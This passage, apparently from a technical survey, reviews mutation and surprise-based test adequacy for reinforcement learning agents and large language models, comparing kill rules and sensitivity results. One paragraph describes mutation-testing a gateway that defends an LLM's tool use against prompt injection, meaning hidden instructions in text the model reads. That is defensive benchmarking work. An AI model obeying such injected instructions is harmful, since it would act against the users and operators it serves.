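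Lu and colleagues proposed mutation testing for deep reinforcement learning agents in 2022. According to *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023), a mutant was killed if its average reward was less than 80 percent of the original agent's. Lu and colleagues applied this rule to a single pair of agents, which is risky because rewards can vary greatly between training runs. Tambon and colleagues used an algorithm called A2C to train 20 unmutated agents to land a simulated spacecraft. The agents' rewards averaged 141, with a standard deviation of 56. If the rewards were normally distributed, the rule would count one of these agents as a killed mutant about a third of the time when comparing it with another.

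RLMutation, the tool that Tambon and colleagues built, has 11 operators at three levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Environment | Add noise to the reward; repeat the previous observation; return a state unrelated to the action |
| Agent | Fail to record that an attempt has ended; use the wrong loss function |
| Policy (the network that chooses actions) | Change the activation function or the training algorithm for the weights |

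They trained 20 copies of each mutant and compared three ways of deciding a kill. The ratio rule requires the mutant's reward to be below 90 percent of the original's in at least 80 percent of the pairs. The reward test applies statistical killing to rewards instead of accuracy. The distance test repeatedly draws ten agents from each group and checks whether the rewards of mutants differ from those of undamaged agents more than undamaged agents differ among themselves. The table gives the number of mutants killed out of 12, for the cart and pole (CartPole) and the spacecraft (LunarLander), with two training algorithms:

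| Environment and algorithm | Ratio rule | Reward test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, PPO | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| CartPole, A2C | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Some of the extra kills that Tambon and colleagues treat as an improvement could be false. Their results include no control that compares two groups of undamaged agents. The reward and distance tests may also kill a mutant because it performs better than the original. With A2C on LunarLander, both tests killed a mutant with a different activation function, although its reward was below 90 percent of the original's in only 20 percent of pairs. Comparing undamaged agents with each other would give about 43 percent, so the change probably helped.

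They also combined pairs of mutations. Of the 12 combinations they evaluated with the reward test, half were harder to kill than their parts, meaning that fewer test environments killed the combination than killed at least one of the two parts. Two faults can partly cancel out, so tests that expose each one separately may miss them together. These results are only suggestive because there were at most nine test environments.

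Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) based the mutation operators in *μPRL* on developers' mistakes. They examined 2,787 items from GitHub and Stack Exchange, identified 48 types of fault, and derived 15 operators, eight of which are in their tool. The operators introduce faults such as training too briefly, exploring too little, and giving too much or too little weight to future rewards.

Their kill rule compares agents in pairs:

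1. Train ten originals and ten mutants, giving each pair the same random seed so that both agents start from the same situations.
2. Run each pair on the tests and count successes and failures.
3. Discard the pairs in which the original fails more often.
4. Apply Fisher's exact test, which checks whether two failure rates differ by more than chance, to each remaining pair.
5. Count the mutant as killed if the difference is significant in at least half of these pairs.

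If an original fails 5 of 100 tests and its mutant fails 15, the p-value is about 0.03 and the pair counts as a kill. If the mutant fails 12, the p-value is about 0.13 and the pair does not count as a kill.

Fisher's test accounts for randomness in the tests but not in training. Suppose a mutation has no effect, agents succeed on 75 percent of tests on average, and randomness in training gives this rate a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the paired agents vary independently, more than half of the remaining pairs would differ significantly, and the harmless mutant would usually count as killed. Shared seeds should reduce this problem, but an unstable algorithm could still produce false kills. Thomas and colleagues repeated the analysis with a resampling method and got the same verdict on 88 percent of 1,700 mutant agents.

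They judged the tool by its sensitivity, the relative gap between the scores of strong and weak tests. Parking is a driving task, Humanoid is a simulated robot, and SAC, TQC and DQN are further training algorithms:

| Environment and algorithm | Weak tests | Strong tests | μPRL sensitivity | RLMutation sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DQN | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0 |
| CartPole, PPO | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0 |
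| LunarLander, PPO | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Parking, SAC | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | not available |
| Parking, TQC | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.96 | not available |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0 | 0.17 | 1.00 | not available |
| Humanoid, TQC | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | not available |

The weak tests already killed 83 to 100 percent of RLMutation's mutants, which left the strong tests little room to do better. DeepMutation++ had much the same problem, because its changes were often so severe that almost any test set exposed them. Thomas and colleagues chose the mildest killable setting for each of their own operators, and μPRL's advantage may come more from this choice than from its basis in real faults.

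The strong tests were also tailored to each mutant. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate network to predict each mutant's failures, then used it to choose 100 starting situations, each with the highest predicted chance of failure among 500 random candidates. The weak set had only 50 situations, all of which the original agent handled comfortably. A tester who doesn't know which fault to look for could not tailor tests in this way, so the gap between two realistic test sets would probably be smaller.

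### Large language models

Few studies have tested surprise-based or mutation-based measures on large language models. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* applied surprise scores to language models for code, but there seem to be no published experiments on whether these scores predict errors in a general-purpose model's open-ended answers. The closest recent work uses parts of the two methods.

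*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) uses a language model's surprise to judge tests against the requirements written in a prompt. It measures the entropy of the model's output on a test, which is high when the model finds the test hard to predict. It then directs the model's attention to one requirement and measures the entropy again. The test covers the requirement if:

entropy with the requirement highlighted − entropy without highlighting < τ

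The threshold τ is zero or negative. Suppose τ is −0.2 and the requirement is to reject passwords shorter than eight characters. If highlighting the requirement lowers the entropy of a test with a seven-character password from 2.0 to 1.6, the difference is −0.4, which is below τ, so the test covers the requirement. This kind of surprise is relative to the prompt rather than the training data, so the tester needs no activation traces.

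*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) applies mutation testing to a gateway that protects a language model's use of tools against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Each mutant changes the verdicts of one stage of the gateway and leaves the other stages alone. A mutant can always flag an attack, never flag one, flag inputs at random at the stage's usual rate, or shuffle the stage's verdicts among its inputs.

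The benchmark kills a mutant if McNemar's test, which uses only the inputs that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, finds a significant difference in accuracy. If only the original is right on 10 inputs and only the mutant is right on 2, the p-value is 0.04 and the mutant is killed. With counts of 8 and 2, the p-value is 0.11 and the mutant survives. Survival doesn't always mean the benchmark is weak, because the mutant may be about as accurate as the original if the stage handles few inputs, or almost no harmless ones. These mutants need no retraining, but they test whether the benchmark can detect changes to a filter, not to the language model.

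*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) comes closer to the model itself by defining 29 mutation operators for attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer relate the words in a text to each other. One operator inverts the mask that controls which words the model can use, and another makes the model reuse out-of-date stored values. The paper uses the mutants to benchmark fault diagnosis, not to score test sets. Some of these faults could occur while a trained model is running, so a tester might be able to introduce them without retraining. That would make them good candidates for adequacy scores.

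The main obstacle to using surprise adequacy is getting the training data, which developers often keep private. Users of a model behind an online interface also can't see its internal values. Generated text could perhaps replace the training data, as DANDI's generated pictures do for image classifiers, but it would have to imitate a far wider range of material.

Even a developer with full access could not store every trace. For a model trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the traces from a layer of 4,096 neurons would fill about 8,200 terabytes at two bytes per value. Storage is mainly a problem for LSA and DSA, because MDSA would need only the averages and a table of about 17 million covariances, which take up less than 70 megabytes at four bytes each. But MDSA's single average would be a poor summary if the traces form many clusters, as they did even for a network that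 only finds names. The developer could also run the model on a sample of the data, as Kim and colleagues did at Hyundai, but a sample could easily miss rare subjects.

Retraining is the main obstacle for mutation testing. DeepCrime trains 20 copies of each mutant, but a developer may be able to afford only one full training run of a large model. TensorMutation, which tries to predict the effect of retraining, has so far excluded networks with more than 6 million connections. Even the LLaMA models that Meta released in 2023 have 7 to 65 billion parameters, according to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026). Developers could still alter trained weights directly, or corrupt the data for a short round of fine-tuning and repeat only that round. The second method would imitate mistakes in fine-tuning but not in the original training.

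Either kind of mutant would also need a suitable kill rule. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and two differently worded answers can both be correct. A tester would therefore have to run the original and the mutant several times on each prompt, decide which answers are acceptable, and compare the error rates. Experience with reinforcement learning suggests also comparing the original with itself as a control.
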